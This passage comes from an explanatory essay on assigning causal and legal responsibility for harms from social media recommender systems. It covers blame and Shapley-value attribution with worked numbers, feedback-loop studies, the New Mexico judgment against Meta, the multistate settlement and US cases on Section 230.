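Investigators can demand such records. French authorities began investigating X in early 2025 after members of parliament complained, and they suspected algorithmic bias, among other things (Morales, 2026, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*). In February 2026 police searched X's Paris office. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists boosting engagement with far-right extremist content among the alleged offences. Musk failed to appear for questioning in April, and investigating judges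 took over the case in May. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor asked them to place Musk, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. Musk has called the investigation politically motivated. In late August, the head of the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*).

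The European Commission is also investigating whether X properly manages the risks of its recommender systems, a question that does not depend on Musk's motives. The investigation has been under way since December 2023, and the Commission extended it in January 2026, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Law Society Gazette's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026) reports that it now covers the switch to a recommender based on Grok, the AI model developed by Musk's company xAI. The Commission does not appear to have announced a finding on X's recommender yet.

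### Why audits of feeds cannot reveal intent

Two companies with identical code, data and users could have managers with different aims. Managers at one might choose a high reply weight because they want people to argue, and managers at the other because they want friends to talk. Every user would see the same feed at either company, so auditors recording what the systems do could not tell the companies apart, however many sock puppet accounts they used.

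In October 2024, Fortune (2024) ran 12 test accounts on X for five days, with interests such as fashion and sports. Musk's posts were among the first three in two-thirds of the sessions. X showed eight of the accounts none of his posts on the first day, but more as the days passed. This pattern could have been produced by a boost for Musk's account, a model that had learned that many people engage with Musk, or a model that responded to some early sign of interest from the test accounts.

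Audits can still help an investigation by testing a company's explanation. If a company blames a pattern on users' clicks, but accounts that never click see the same pattern, those accounts' own clicks can't be the cause. An audit can also show when a feed changed, so investigators can compare the change with messages and code from that day.

### Blame without intent

People often blame someone for a harm that the person did not intend. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness that leaves intention out entirely. It starts with how much more likely the action $a$ made the harm than an alternative $a'$ would have:

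$$\delta = \max\big(0,\; P(\text{harm} \mid a) - P(\text{harm} \mid a')\big)$$

They then reduce the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

$$\text{blame} = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of each action, and $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger $N$ is, the less cost reduces blame. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blame is the highest that any of them gives.

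Suppose that a ranking has a 50% chance of causing a serious harm and a calmer ranking has a 10% chance. The calmer one costs the company 2 more, and $N$ is 10. The degree of blame is then 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the calmer ranking cost nothing extra, it would be 0.4. The exact figure means little, because $N$ is a matter of judgement, but the formula shows why a cheap alternative weakens a company's defence.

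The result also depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. A team that never considered the harm might sincerely assign it zero probability under both rankings, which would make the team's blame zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject this excuse with the example of a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warning that it can kill patients with a heart condition. They judge the doctor by the probability the doctor would have assigned after reading the warning. For a recommender system, that means the probability designers would have assigned after a reasonable risk assessment. If such an assessment would have found no added risk, the effect was unforeseeable and the blame is zero, at least the first time.

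## Dividing one harm among causes that act together

The formula for blameworthiness compares one party's action with the alternatives that party had. People often want to divide a harm between several parties instead, for example 60% to the company and 40% to its users. There are several rules for doing this, and they can produce very different shares from the same facts.

### Three factors and 24 extra posts

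Suppose researchers could switch three factors on and off on a platform: a raised reply weight (D), a model that learns from engagement (L), and users who respond to anger (U). They switch U off by testing the feed on people who don't respond to anger. They count the harmful posts in every 100 that the platform shows. The numbers are invented.

| Factors present | Harmful posts per 100 |
|---|---|
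| None | 2 |
| D | 2 |
| L | 4 |
| U | 4 |
| D and L | 6 |
| D and U | 8 |
| L and U | 10 |
| D, L and U | 26 |

Together the three factors add 24 harmful posts. Removing D from the full system lowers the count by 16, from 26 to 10. Removing L instead lowers it by 18, and removing U lowers it by 20. These reductions add up to 54, or 225% of the harm. If each factor is instead added alone to a system with none of them, D adds no harmful posts and L and U add 2 each. These increases add up to only 4, which leaves 20 posts unexplained.

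Both calculations are correct. A total is easy to divide when its parts add up. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives the example of a company whose profit is the sum of its divisions' profits. Here the factors interact, meaning the effect of one depends on which others are present. The raised reply weight does nothing alone but adds 16 posts when the other two factors are present.

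Sorting the posts by what they need in order to appear shows where the 54 comes from. The counts above fit the following pattern.

| What the posts need | Number of posts |
|---|---|
| None of the factors | 2 |
| L | 2 |
| U | 2 |
| D and L | 2 |
| D and U | 4 |
| L and U | 4 |
| D, L and U | 10 |

Removing D eliminates every post that needs D, which is 2 + 4 + 10 = 16. A post that needs two factors disappears when either is removed, so it is counted twice when the three reductions are added, and a post that needs all three is counted three times. The total is therefore 4 + (2 × 10) + (3 × 10) = 54. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty, because the fractions of a disease that they attribute to different exposures can add up to more than 100%, according to *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*.

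### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, always divides the total exactly. It adds the factors one at a time, records how much each one contributes when it arrives, and averages over every possible order. *MACIE* (2025), a paper on explaining the joint behaviour of several AI agents, gives the general formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq A \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[Y(S \cup \{i\}) - Y(S)\big]$$

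Here $A$ is the set of all $n$ factors, $S$ is a set of factors already present, and $Y(S)$ is the outcome with only those factors. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in $S$ come before factor $i$. Three factors can be added in six orders, and D contributes the following in each.

| Order of adding | Posts before D | Posts after D | Added by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, L, U | 2 | 2 | 0 |
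| D, U, L | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| L, D, U | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| U, D, L | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| L, U, D | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| U, L, D | 10 | 26 | 16 |

D's Shapley value is (0 + 0 + 2 + 4 + 16 + 16) / 6 = 6.33. The same calculation gives 8.33 for L and 9.33 for U, and the three values add up to 24. The rule splits each post equally among the factors it needs, so D gets half of the 2 posts that need D and L, half of the 4 that need D and U, and a third of the 10 that need all three.

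Calculating this requires knowing the outcome for every combination of factors. Three factors have 8 combinations, but ten have 1,024, so researchers usually estimate the value from a random sample of combinations.

Splitting responsibility equally between causes that act together is a judgement about fairness that someone has to make, even when the shares are calculated from data. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of lung cancer, citing a risk of 0.12% for people who neither smoke nor have worked with asbestos, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. For people exposed to both, removing smoking would lower the risk by 85% and removing asbestos would lower it by 79%. The paper assumes that neither exposure ever prevents cancer, and it divides responsibility equally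 whenever a case needed both exposures or either one would have been enough. Smoking then gets 51.77% of the responsibility and asbestos 45.57%, the same as their Shapley values, and the remaining 2.66% goes to background causes.

### What the shares can and cannot settle

Each rule is useful for a different decision. A regulator who can change only one factor should look at how many posts removing it would cut, which is 16 for the reply weight. The regulator should not add these reductions together, because removing both D and L would cut 22 posts, not 34. The effect of a factor alone matters to someone building a new platform who is considering that feature without the others. The Shapley value suits people who have to split a fixed bill and see no reason to put any factor first.

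Sometimes there does seem to be a reason to choose one order. If users already responded to anger when the company introduced a learning model, and the company raised the reply weight last, adding the factors in historical order gives U 2 posts, L 6 and D 16. If the weight had come first and the users' response to anger last, D would get 0, L 4 and U 20. Advertisers often use an extreme version of this rule, giving all the credit for a sale to the last advert the customer clicked.

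People who agree on every number in the first table can still disagree about how to divide the blame, and no further experiment would settle their disagreement. Even the Shapley value depends on how we count the causes, although the platform stays the same. The company chose both the reply weight and the use of a learning model, so we could treat D and L as one factor. The company's share is then 13 posts and the users' share is 11, compared with 14.67 and 9.33 when we counted D and L separately and added their shares.

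Causal shares also leave out much of what matters for blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) lists intention and knowledge alongside causation as parts of moral responsibility. It also mentions the objection that the Shapley value can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a shared task.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) applies the Shapley value to blame. In its main example, 100 fishermen share a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, and so does the same. Each is right that holding back alone would not have saved the fish, so the formula for a single person's blame gives almost zero for everyone. Users of a large platform are in a similar position, since one person's angry reply hardly affects what the model learns. Friedenberg and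 Halpern therefore calculate the blame of groups first, taking into account how hard it would have been for the members to coordinate, and then divide it among individuals.

Suppose that either the company or its users could have cut the risk of a serious harm from 50% to 10%. Changing the ranking would have cost the company 1, while organizing millions of users would have cost them 9. With $N$ = 10, the company's blame on its own is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the users' is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Their best joint option was for the company to act, so their joint blame is also 0.36. The Shapley value then gives the company (0.36 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.34 and the users (0.04 + 0) / 2 = 0.02. Users get about 6% of the blame here, compared with 39% of the extra posts in the earlier example. These figures depend on judgements about costs, and Friedenberg and Halpern say their definition captures at best one of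 the ways people use the word "blame".

### When recommendations change demand

In the example with 24 extra posts, each factor could be turned on or off without changing the others. On a real platform, recommendations can change what users respond to, so U is partly a result of D and L.

Suppose a user initially wants 10% of their feed to be angry posts. The recommender always shows 5 percentage points more than the user currently wants, and each month the user's demand moves a tenth of the way towards what the feed shows. If $d_t$ is demand in month $t$ and $s_t$ is the share shown, then

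$$s_t = d_t + 5, \qquad d_{t+1} = d_t + 0.1\,(s_t - d_t)$$

and demand rises by half a point a month.

| Month | Share the user wants | Share the feed shows | Gap from current demand | Gap from original demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 12 | 16% | 21% | 5 points | 11 points |
| 24 | 22% | 27% | 5 points | 17 points |

After two years, an auditor would find that the user wanted 22% and got 27%, and might attribute only 5 points to the recommender. If the user's taste would otherwise have stayed at the original 10%, the true effect is 17 points. The experiment with counterfactual bots is open to this error. Conversely, if an election would have made the user angrier anyway, comparing the feed with the original 10% would overstate the recommender's effect. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and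 colleagues (2025) conclude that comparing users' choices with YouTube's recommendations at a single moment is not enough to untangle the history behind them.

### Direct and indirect effects

One way to describe such a history is to separate a recommender's direct and indirect effects. The direct effect of a ranking comes from the posts it selects now. An indirect effect comes through something else the ranking changed, such as which accounts a user follows.

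Let $Y(r, f)$ be the number of harmful posts per 100 in a user's feed, where $r$ is 1 with the ranking on and 0 with it off. The list $f_1$ contains the accounts the user follows after using the ranking, and $f_0$ those the user would have followed without it. The total effect is

$$Y(1,f_1) - Y(0,f_0) = \underbrace{[\,Y(1,f_1) - Y(0,f_1)\,]}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{[\,Y(0,f_1) - Y(0,f_0)\,]}_{\text{indirect}}$$

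Suppose the feed contains 4 harmful posts with the old list and no ranking, 7 with the new list and no ranking, 8 with the old list and ranking, and 15 with the new list and ranking. The total effect is 15 − 4 = 11. If we measure the direct effect with the new list, it is 15 − 7 = 8, and the indirect effect, measured without ranking, is 7 − 4 = 3. If we measure the direct effect with the old list instead, it is 8 − 4 = 4, and the indirect effect, measured with ranking, is 15 − 8 = 7. Because the ranking and the list interact, 3 and 7 are both correct values for the effect that passed through followed accounts.

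Gauthier and colleagues found extra conservative posts in chronological feeds after seven weeks of X's ranking. They are an estimate of the indirect effect with the ranking off. Users chose whom to follow, but some would have chosen differently without the ranking. Those choices were part of how the ranking led to the extra posts, so X can't treat them as independent and subtract them from the ranking's effect.

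Indirect effects also spread from person to person. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a nationwide experiment in which Facebook let Americans announce that they had voted and see how many others had. It produced about 60,000 extra votes among people who saw this information and another 280,000 through their friends. A study that counted only the direct effect would miss more than four-fifths of the total.

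### Simulated feedback loops

Simulations let researchers run the same loop with and without a recommender for years, which is rarely possible with real users. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* starts from real records of Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening. Simulated customers then choose each item either from a list of 20 recommendations or from other items they know about, and the recommender retrains every month for two years. The researchers varied the probability that a customer uses the recommendations from 0 to 1 and tested eight kinds of recommender.

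At the end of the two years, simulated Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations had spread their listening more evenly than those who relied on them less. The Amazon results were weaker and varied between recommenders. The same researchers had reported greater individual diversity in an earlier simulation, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025). But when they followed each group of users over time, individual diversity fell at every level of reliance, and they now call the apparent gain illusory.

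That conclusion goes too far as a claim about what the recommender caused. The fall also occurred at zero reliance, where nobody uses the recommendations, so the recommender can't be the only cause. Of the items that simulated users consider on their own, 40% come from past favourites, which could narrow their choices without any recommender. The recommender's effect is the difference between users who rely on recommendations and users who don't, at the same date. By that comparison, the Last.fm recommenders increased individual diversity.

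The effect on all customers together is clearer. On Amazon, most recommenders concentrated sales on fewer products. The measure used in the study is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every product sells equally and close to 1 if one product takes nearly all sales. With one recommender, the coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone did. Another recommender had a much smaller effect, so the concentration depended on which method the designers chose as well as on the feedback loop.

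D'Ignazi and colleagues combined simulations with real participants. Each person saw ten news articles about the same event, clicked on one, and said whether they would like or share it. These responses changed the order in which later participants saw the articles. The ranking had two adjustable settings: personalization, which excluded clicks from people with different politics, and an engagement reward, which gave extra weight to likes and shares. With both settings at their maximum, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often than with both off.

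The experiment used 1,534 people and 24 separate rankings. Each ranking learned only from its own participants, so the feedback loop could develop in one version without affecting the other. However, each combination of topic and version had only three rankings. The study measures only how clicks alter a ranking, because participants' tastes had little time to change in response.

D'Ignazi and colleagues tested only two of the four possible combinations of settings on people, so their experiment cannot show how much each setting contributed. They acknowledge that separating the effects experimentally would require testing all four. In their simulations, personalization had the stronger effect. The simulated results correlated well with the experimental ones (0.88), but this comparison covers only the two combinations tested on people.

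### One boosted video and weeks of extra use

The bedtime campaign that Luo and colleagues studied shows a similar loop on a live platform. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, one of China's largest short-video services boosted bedtime videos for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. The researchers analysed 100,000 people from that group and 100,000 from the rest. Once a bedtime video had appeared in someone's feed, the platform stopped the boost for that person. Users typically receive about 400 videos a day, so the boost directly changed at most one in 400.

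Only 18.5% of the boosted group saw a bedtime video, compared with 2.3% of the comparison group, so the average 14.75% increase in late-night use came from a minority. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a video because of the boost. That percentage is relative to the average user. People who are on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. use it at night more than average, so the rise relative to their own habits was smaller. In the eighth week after the campaign, the boosted group's late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Their total use was about 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was undetectable.

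To find out whether the system or the users had changed, the researchers split viewing into two parts:

$$\text{videos played} = \text{videos recommended} \times \text{share of those that users play}$$

Over the following eight weeks, games took up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations than in the comparison group, and books took up a 2.4% smaller share. The categories that gained most tended to be those that celebrity fans had been shown before the campaign. Users also played a larger share of what they were shown in almost every category, but this increase had no significant link to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues argue that if the celebrities had only advertised related videos, users would have become more interested in those categories in particular. They conclude that the system had learned from the campaign.

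This is reasonable evidence that the recommendations changed, but it doesn't fully separate the system's effects from those of its users. The platform recommends what people play, so a change in taste would also change the recommendations. People may play more because the system has become better at choosing videos or because they like the app more. One of the paper's other arguments is weak. The effect on celebrity recommendations appeared largest among people who had previously received a moderate number of them, as the learning explanation predicts, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

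A stronger test would use four groups. The platform would boost the videos for two of them, and would exclude the campaign week's clicks from training for one boosted and one unboosted group. If late-night use stayed high only in the boosted group whose clicks the system had learned from, the boost and the learning would both be but-for causes of the lasting increase. If Luo and colleagues are right, so would the users' existing taste for celebrities. The experiment would measure how strongly the boost and the learning interact, but someone would still have to choose a rule for dividing the increase between them.

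### When the causes can be separated

Researchers can isolate a cause most reliably when they change one factor, measure the result quickly, and know that behaviour has stayed the same in the meantime. Ali and colleagues came close to this when they swapped the pictures on two Facebook adverts and saw the audiences reverse within an hour. Even then, researchers measure only the effect of changing one factor while the others stay as they are, like the 16 posts that removing D would save.

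Randomized experiments on individuals also work well for decisions that individuals make. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of someone considering a few weeks away from social media. Participants in such an experiment live among people who are still using it, as would the person taking the break. The same experiment is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone left, because a teenager's well-being depends partly on whether their friends leave too.

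Even the direction of an effect can change over time. A two-week study of people quitting smoking would record irritability and weight gain but miss the health benefits. Similarly, a short trial of a calmer feed could record boredom and miss a later improvement, or record an improvement that later fades.

One remedy is to assign whole networks of friends, or whole online communities, to the same version of a feed, as companies have long done to test their own features. This captures effects that pass between friends, but the estimates are less precise because there are fewer independent groups to compare. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect that experiments on individuals usually underestimate effects on society. Their expectation is a reason not to treat a null result as proof that a platform is harmless, but it isn't evidence of hidden harm, because people's reactions to one another can also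 weaken or reverse an effect.

A long experiment on whole communities would come closest to measuring everything that a new ranking causes. But by the end, the model would have retrained, users would have followed different accounts, and publishers would have changed what they post. The measured effect would include these reactions, and researchers would need further experiments to separate them.

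## How courts and regulators have assigned responsibility

Courts have to decide cases before researchers have run every experiment that would help, and they can because holding one party responsible for a harm doesn't require isolating each cause. It does require more than causation. In the example of posts A and B, the users who replied to the inflammatory post were as much a but-for cause of its success as the company that raised the reply weight, but it is hard to imagine a court making them pay damages for replying.

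### What the law adds to causation

People who sue a company over carelessness usually claim negligence. They have to show that the company owed them a duty to take reasonable care and should have foreseen the kind of harm they suffered. Whether the company was careless often depends on what it knew and whether it had a safer alternative at a reasonable cost, so its internal tests and memos are important evidence.

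The company's conduct must also have contributed enough to the harm. New Mexico's standard jury instruction defines a cause as something that contributes to bringing about the harm and is "reasonably connected as a significant link" to it. A judge can add the but-for condition, which requires that the harm would not have occurred without the conduct. The cause does not have to be the only or most recent one, so a company can't escape liability merely by showing that users' clicks also contributed.

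How much a defendant must have known depends on the legal claim. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an attack by the Islamic State group argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided terrorism, partly by recommending the group's material. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It reasoned that the algorithms matched any content with any user likely to be interested, which was not the knowing and substantial help the law required. The same facts might lead to a different result under a law that required only carelessness.

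### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, and the case went to trial in two parts in 2026. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's judgment of 6 August, a jury first decided whether Meta had misled young people about the risks of its platforms. Judge Bryan Biedscheid then decided, without a jury, whether the platforms had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. A traditional example is polluting a river where the whole town fishes.

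The jury in the New Mexico case against Meta had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state had used a platform but would have stayed away if properly informed of the risks. It found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. Because the estimate depended on what users would have done if warned, Meta could have owed the same penalty whichever part of its system had created the risks. The verdict therefore does not show whether the ranking created them.

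The judge discussed the recommender in more detail in the findings on nuisance. Narayanan testified as an expert that recommendation algorithms pursue "goals that are set for the algorithm by the developers". The trained model may select a particular post, but people decided to train it to increase engagement. Narayanan also listed other goals that Meta could have set, such as education, safety, what users say they value, or longer-term benefits. The judge accepted that Meta had alternatives, though the judgment cites no test of how much harm any of them would have prevented.

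New Mexico's nuisance statute covers only people who act knowingly, and the judge had a good deal of evidence about what Meta knew. An internal report from 2018 described autoplay, endless scrolling and unimportant notifications as "addictive-like". A presentation from May 2020 explained that teenagers' immature brains made them very vulnerable to novelty and reward. Another, from August 2022, reported that 18.3% of Instagram's teenage users showed signs of problematic use over one week. Staff wrote in June 2023 that engagement had an especially strong influence on what teenagers were shown. The judge found Meta liable under both the statute and the older common law of nuisance, which does not require knowledge.

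The judge found that WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, did not contribute to the nuisance because it does not recommend people or content. Strangers can contact children on WhatsApp too, so this finding implies that recommendations caused much of the danger on Instagram and Facebook. But the three services also differ in who uses them and why, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence than an experiment that switched recommendations off.

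Meta argued that other companies and other hardships had contributed to teenagers' distress. The judge agreed that they had, but still held Meta responsible. In a 2024 survey, 73% of American teenagers used YouTube every day and 57% used TikTok, compared with 50% for Instagram and 20% for Facebook. But school staff testified that Instagram caused them the most trouble, and the judge gave more weight to whether use was harmful than to how common it was. He relied on a California case about lead paint, in which each manufacturer was liable even though others had sold the same product. He also cited the rule that people who injure someone unusually fragile are liable for the full injury, so poverty and abuse in New Mexico did not excuse Meta.

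### One child in five

The judgment also contains a but-for estimate from Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state. Ward estimated that 21% of New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 who had a mental health concern would not have had it without social media, a group equal to one in ten of all children that age. Together, these figures imply that nearly half of all children that age had at least one concern, so Ward's definition of a concern must have been broad.

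Ward used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students, adjusted for other influences that the survey had recorded, and reviewed published studies. A common way to turn a difference in risk into an estimate like this is

$$\text{fraction caused} = \frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

where $RR$ is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among otherwise similar people who were not. For example, the survey showed that high school students who used social media more than once an hour were 23% more likely to feel persistently sad or hopeless than those who used it less. If heavy use caused the entire difference, $RR$ is 1.23 and heavy use was responsible for 0.23 / 1.23, or about 19%, of the cases among heavy users. If half the difference arose because unhappy students turned to social media, $RR$ falls to 1.115 and the fraction to about 10%.

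Ward's estimate has the same weakness. Students reported their habits and moods in the same year, so the survey can't show which came first, and Ward could adjust only for influences that the survey measured. Meta's expert Justin McCrary criticized the analysis, but the judge found McCrary's presentation of the data incomplete and considered Ward's more thorough.

The estimate also compares children's lives with and without all social media, including TikTok, Snapchat and messages from classmates, so it does not isolate the effect of Meta's algorithm. If only Instagram had been unavailable, some teenagers would have spent the time on another app. When he rejected strict age checks for Meta, the judge likewise predicted that they would push users towards its competitors. He therefore relied on other evidence to connect the harm to Meta, such as the testimony from schools and Meta's internal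 research. He added that, even without the percentages, he would have expected Meta's practices to increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep.

A figure of 21% is more useful in a case about a whole state than in one about a single child. A person suing in a civil case normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. For an affected child picked at random, Ward's estimate suggests a chance of about one in five that the harm would not have occurred without social media. The formula gives more than 50% only when the risk ratio exceeds 2. Lawyers for a particular child would need further evidence, such as records of how that child used the app and when the symptoms began.

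### What Meta has to pay and change

The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, on top of the jury's penalty. Of this, $420 million is for treatment, and most of the rest is for screening and prevention. The judge cut the state's proposed plan from 15 years to five because a longer one would cover harms that did not yet exist, and reduced the amounts further to reflect Meta's share of the market.

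Market share is another rule for dividing responsibility for a harm, alongside the Shapley value and the historical order of causes. It is easy to apply, but it assumes that companies do harm in proportion to their size. The judge rejected a similar assumption when he held that Instagram's effects mattered more than how often teenagers used it. He did not publish the percentage he used, so outsiders can't work out how much the adjustment saved Meta.

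Besides the payment, Meta must stop most notifications to New Mexico users under 18 at night and during school hours, hide the number of likes by default, and limit their use of Facebook and Instagram to a combined 90 hours a month. It may not recommend their accounts to adults they are not connected to. Other orders cover warnings, age checks, sexual exploitation and conversations with Meta's chatbots.

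The judge also found that recommendations "can create harmful feedback loops" and lead users down rabbit holes. He did not estimate how often such loops occur or how much of the demand came from the users themselves. Despite finding the loops harmful, he ordered no changes to the algorithm's design. He considered the state's proposals too vague to measure, and compared them to putting a polluting factory under outside management to stop its pollution. He thought they would probably also violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, the main American law on liability for users' posts, because they would have changed how Meta displayed content.

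He did not restrict autoplay or infinite scrolling, for similar reasons and because Meta's competitors use them too. Restricting one company could have damaged its business without protecting teenagers who switched to another. Raw Story's *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, praised the judgment but complained that decades-old laws still limited what his office could do to protect children.

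The ban on recommending teenagers' accounts to adults does change what the recommender produces. Unlike the proposals the judge refused, it is a simple rule that Meta can check, and it applies to suggested contacts rather than the ranking of posts. It also blocks the pattern Meta found in its 2019 test, whether or not anyone can explain how the system learned it.

### A verdict in Los Angeles and a national settlement

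In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube in the case of K.G.M., a young woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had harmed her mental health. The trial court refused to overturn the verdict, and the case has gone to appeal. California juries decide whether a company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in someone's harm, which it can be even if family problems or other apps also contributed. Because the verdict concerns one person's history, it doesn't establish that the apps harm most teenagers. Similarly, a study that found no average effect wouldn't prove that they had never harmed anyone.

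A larger trial began in August. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) reported that California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were the first of 29 states to try claims that Meta had broken their consumer protection laws. The trial would also cover all 29 states' claims that Meta had illegally collected children's data. A jury would advise the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who would make the final decision.

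The parties settled on 26 August, eight days after the trial began. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. They will also be able to choose a non-personalized feed, and an independent auditor will monitor compliance. The judge approved the agreement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. New Mexico is not among the states the attorney general's office lists. Texas reached a separate agreement, which brings the potential total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*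 (2026).

The settlement gives teenagers a choice about the algorithm. The New Mexico judge had not thought he could order this, but a company can agree to terms that a court might lack the power to impose. To address the problem of acting against only one company, the settlement lowers the daily limit to one hour and sets the overnight block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other platforms accept similar terms. PBS's *Meta reaches 17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that Meta urged its rivals to adopt similar measures.

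The case settled before the court ruled on how far Meta's design had caused the harm. The size of the payment is poor evidence of this, since companies also settle to avoid legal costs, damaging testimony and the risk of a larger loss. Other courts may still have to decide that question. Livermore Vine reports that parents and school districts are still suing Meta, and that Google, Snap and TikTok face similar claims.

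### Why American cases depend on who made the choice

Under Section 230, passed in 1996, courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. A platform is usually immune if a harm came from a user's post, but may be liable if the harm came from something the platform did. Lawyers therefore argue about the same distinctions that researchers do, and a court's decision on them can end a case before anyone examines the evidence of harm.

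Plaintiffs can get around Section 230 by showing that the company's duty had nothing to do with publishing. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim over a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. The families argued that the filter and the app's reward system together encouraged dangerous driving, a complaint that did not depend on what anyone posted. Nevada's highest court used similar reasoning in 2025 when it allowed a claim that TikTok had designed its app to keep young users on it for as long as possible. The New Mexico judge relied on both cases.

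In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered First Amendment challenges to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it applies its own standards to select and arrange other people's posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts and expressly did not decide whether the First Amendment also protects feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

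Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the majority, wrote separately about choices that people delegate to software. She asked whether a human being with free-speech rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and rely on it to determine what counts as hateful. She raised a similar doubt about an algorithm that simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like. These doubts closely match the distinction between designer choice, learned behaviour and user feedback. The more a platform leaves to a trained model, as X now does, the harder it may be to call the result the owners' speech.

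A federal appeals court soon applied *Moody* against a platform in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A mother sued after TikTok's feed recommended a video of a "blackout challenge" to her ten-year-old daughter, who died trying to copy it. The court held that if TikTok's selection of videos was its own expression, it was not merely someone else's content, so Section 230 did not protect TikTok from the claim. The court suggested that the result might have been different if the girl had searched for the video. Her request would then have been a more direct cause of what TikTok showed her.

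| How the harmful feature or feed came about | First Amendment | Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| The company applied its own standards to posts | Probably protects the selection (*Moody*) | May not protect the company (*Anderson*) |
| The system only followed users' past behaviour | Unsettled (*Moody* left this open) | Courts disagree |
| The feature worked the same way whatever the posts contained | Weaker protection | Does not protect the company (*Lemmon*) |

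Given the first row, companies that describe their rankings as editorial judgments to claim free speech protection may lose their immunity for other people's posts. Companies reply that the two protections are compatible, because selecting and arranging material is what publishers do and Section 230 was written to protect publishers. Another federal appeals court largely accepted this argument in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), where it dismissed a claim that Facebook's algorithm helped radicalize a mass murderer. Until the Supreme Court settles the disagreement, a company could be immune for the same ranking in one part of the country but not in another.

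### Can a court separate design from content?

Critics of these lawsuits argue that the distinction between design and content is artificial. They reason that nobody would stay awake to scroll through blank posts, so infinite scroll does harm only because of what the posts contain. They therefore see blaming the design as a way to punish platforms for lawful speech.

The New Mexico judgment gives the critics some support. The judge treated the state's claim as one about design when deciding whether Meta was liable, but he did not order changes to autoplay, infinite scrolling or recommendations because he found them closely tied to how Meta presents content. Meta must therefore help pay for harm to which these features contributed, but it may keep them. One defence of this result is that an order to redesign a feed controls future speech more directly than a payment does. But having to pay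 $567 million also gives a company a strong reason to change its feed, so the practical difference may be small.

The posts are usually a but-for cause, as the critics say, but the design can be one too. It is better to draw the line by how each feature works. A court can judge a 2 a.m. notification without considering its content, because any notification at that hour can wake a child. A rule that demotes hostile posts depends entirely on content. A reply weight falls in between, since it is the same for every post but favours the kind that people argue with. Courts are likely to find these in-between cases hardest, and most research findings about ranking concern such cases.

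The other main criticism is that the science is too weak. Three of Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Meta also put in evidence a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which mentions gun violence, poverty, isolation and other proposed explanations for the decline in teenagers' mental health. The judge replied that these experts had considered too little of the evidence. He preferred to weigh surveys, experiments, internal documents and doctors' experience together, as the state's experts had done.

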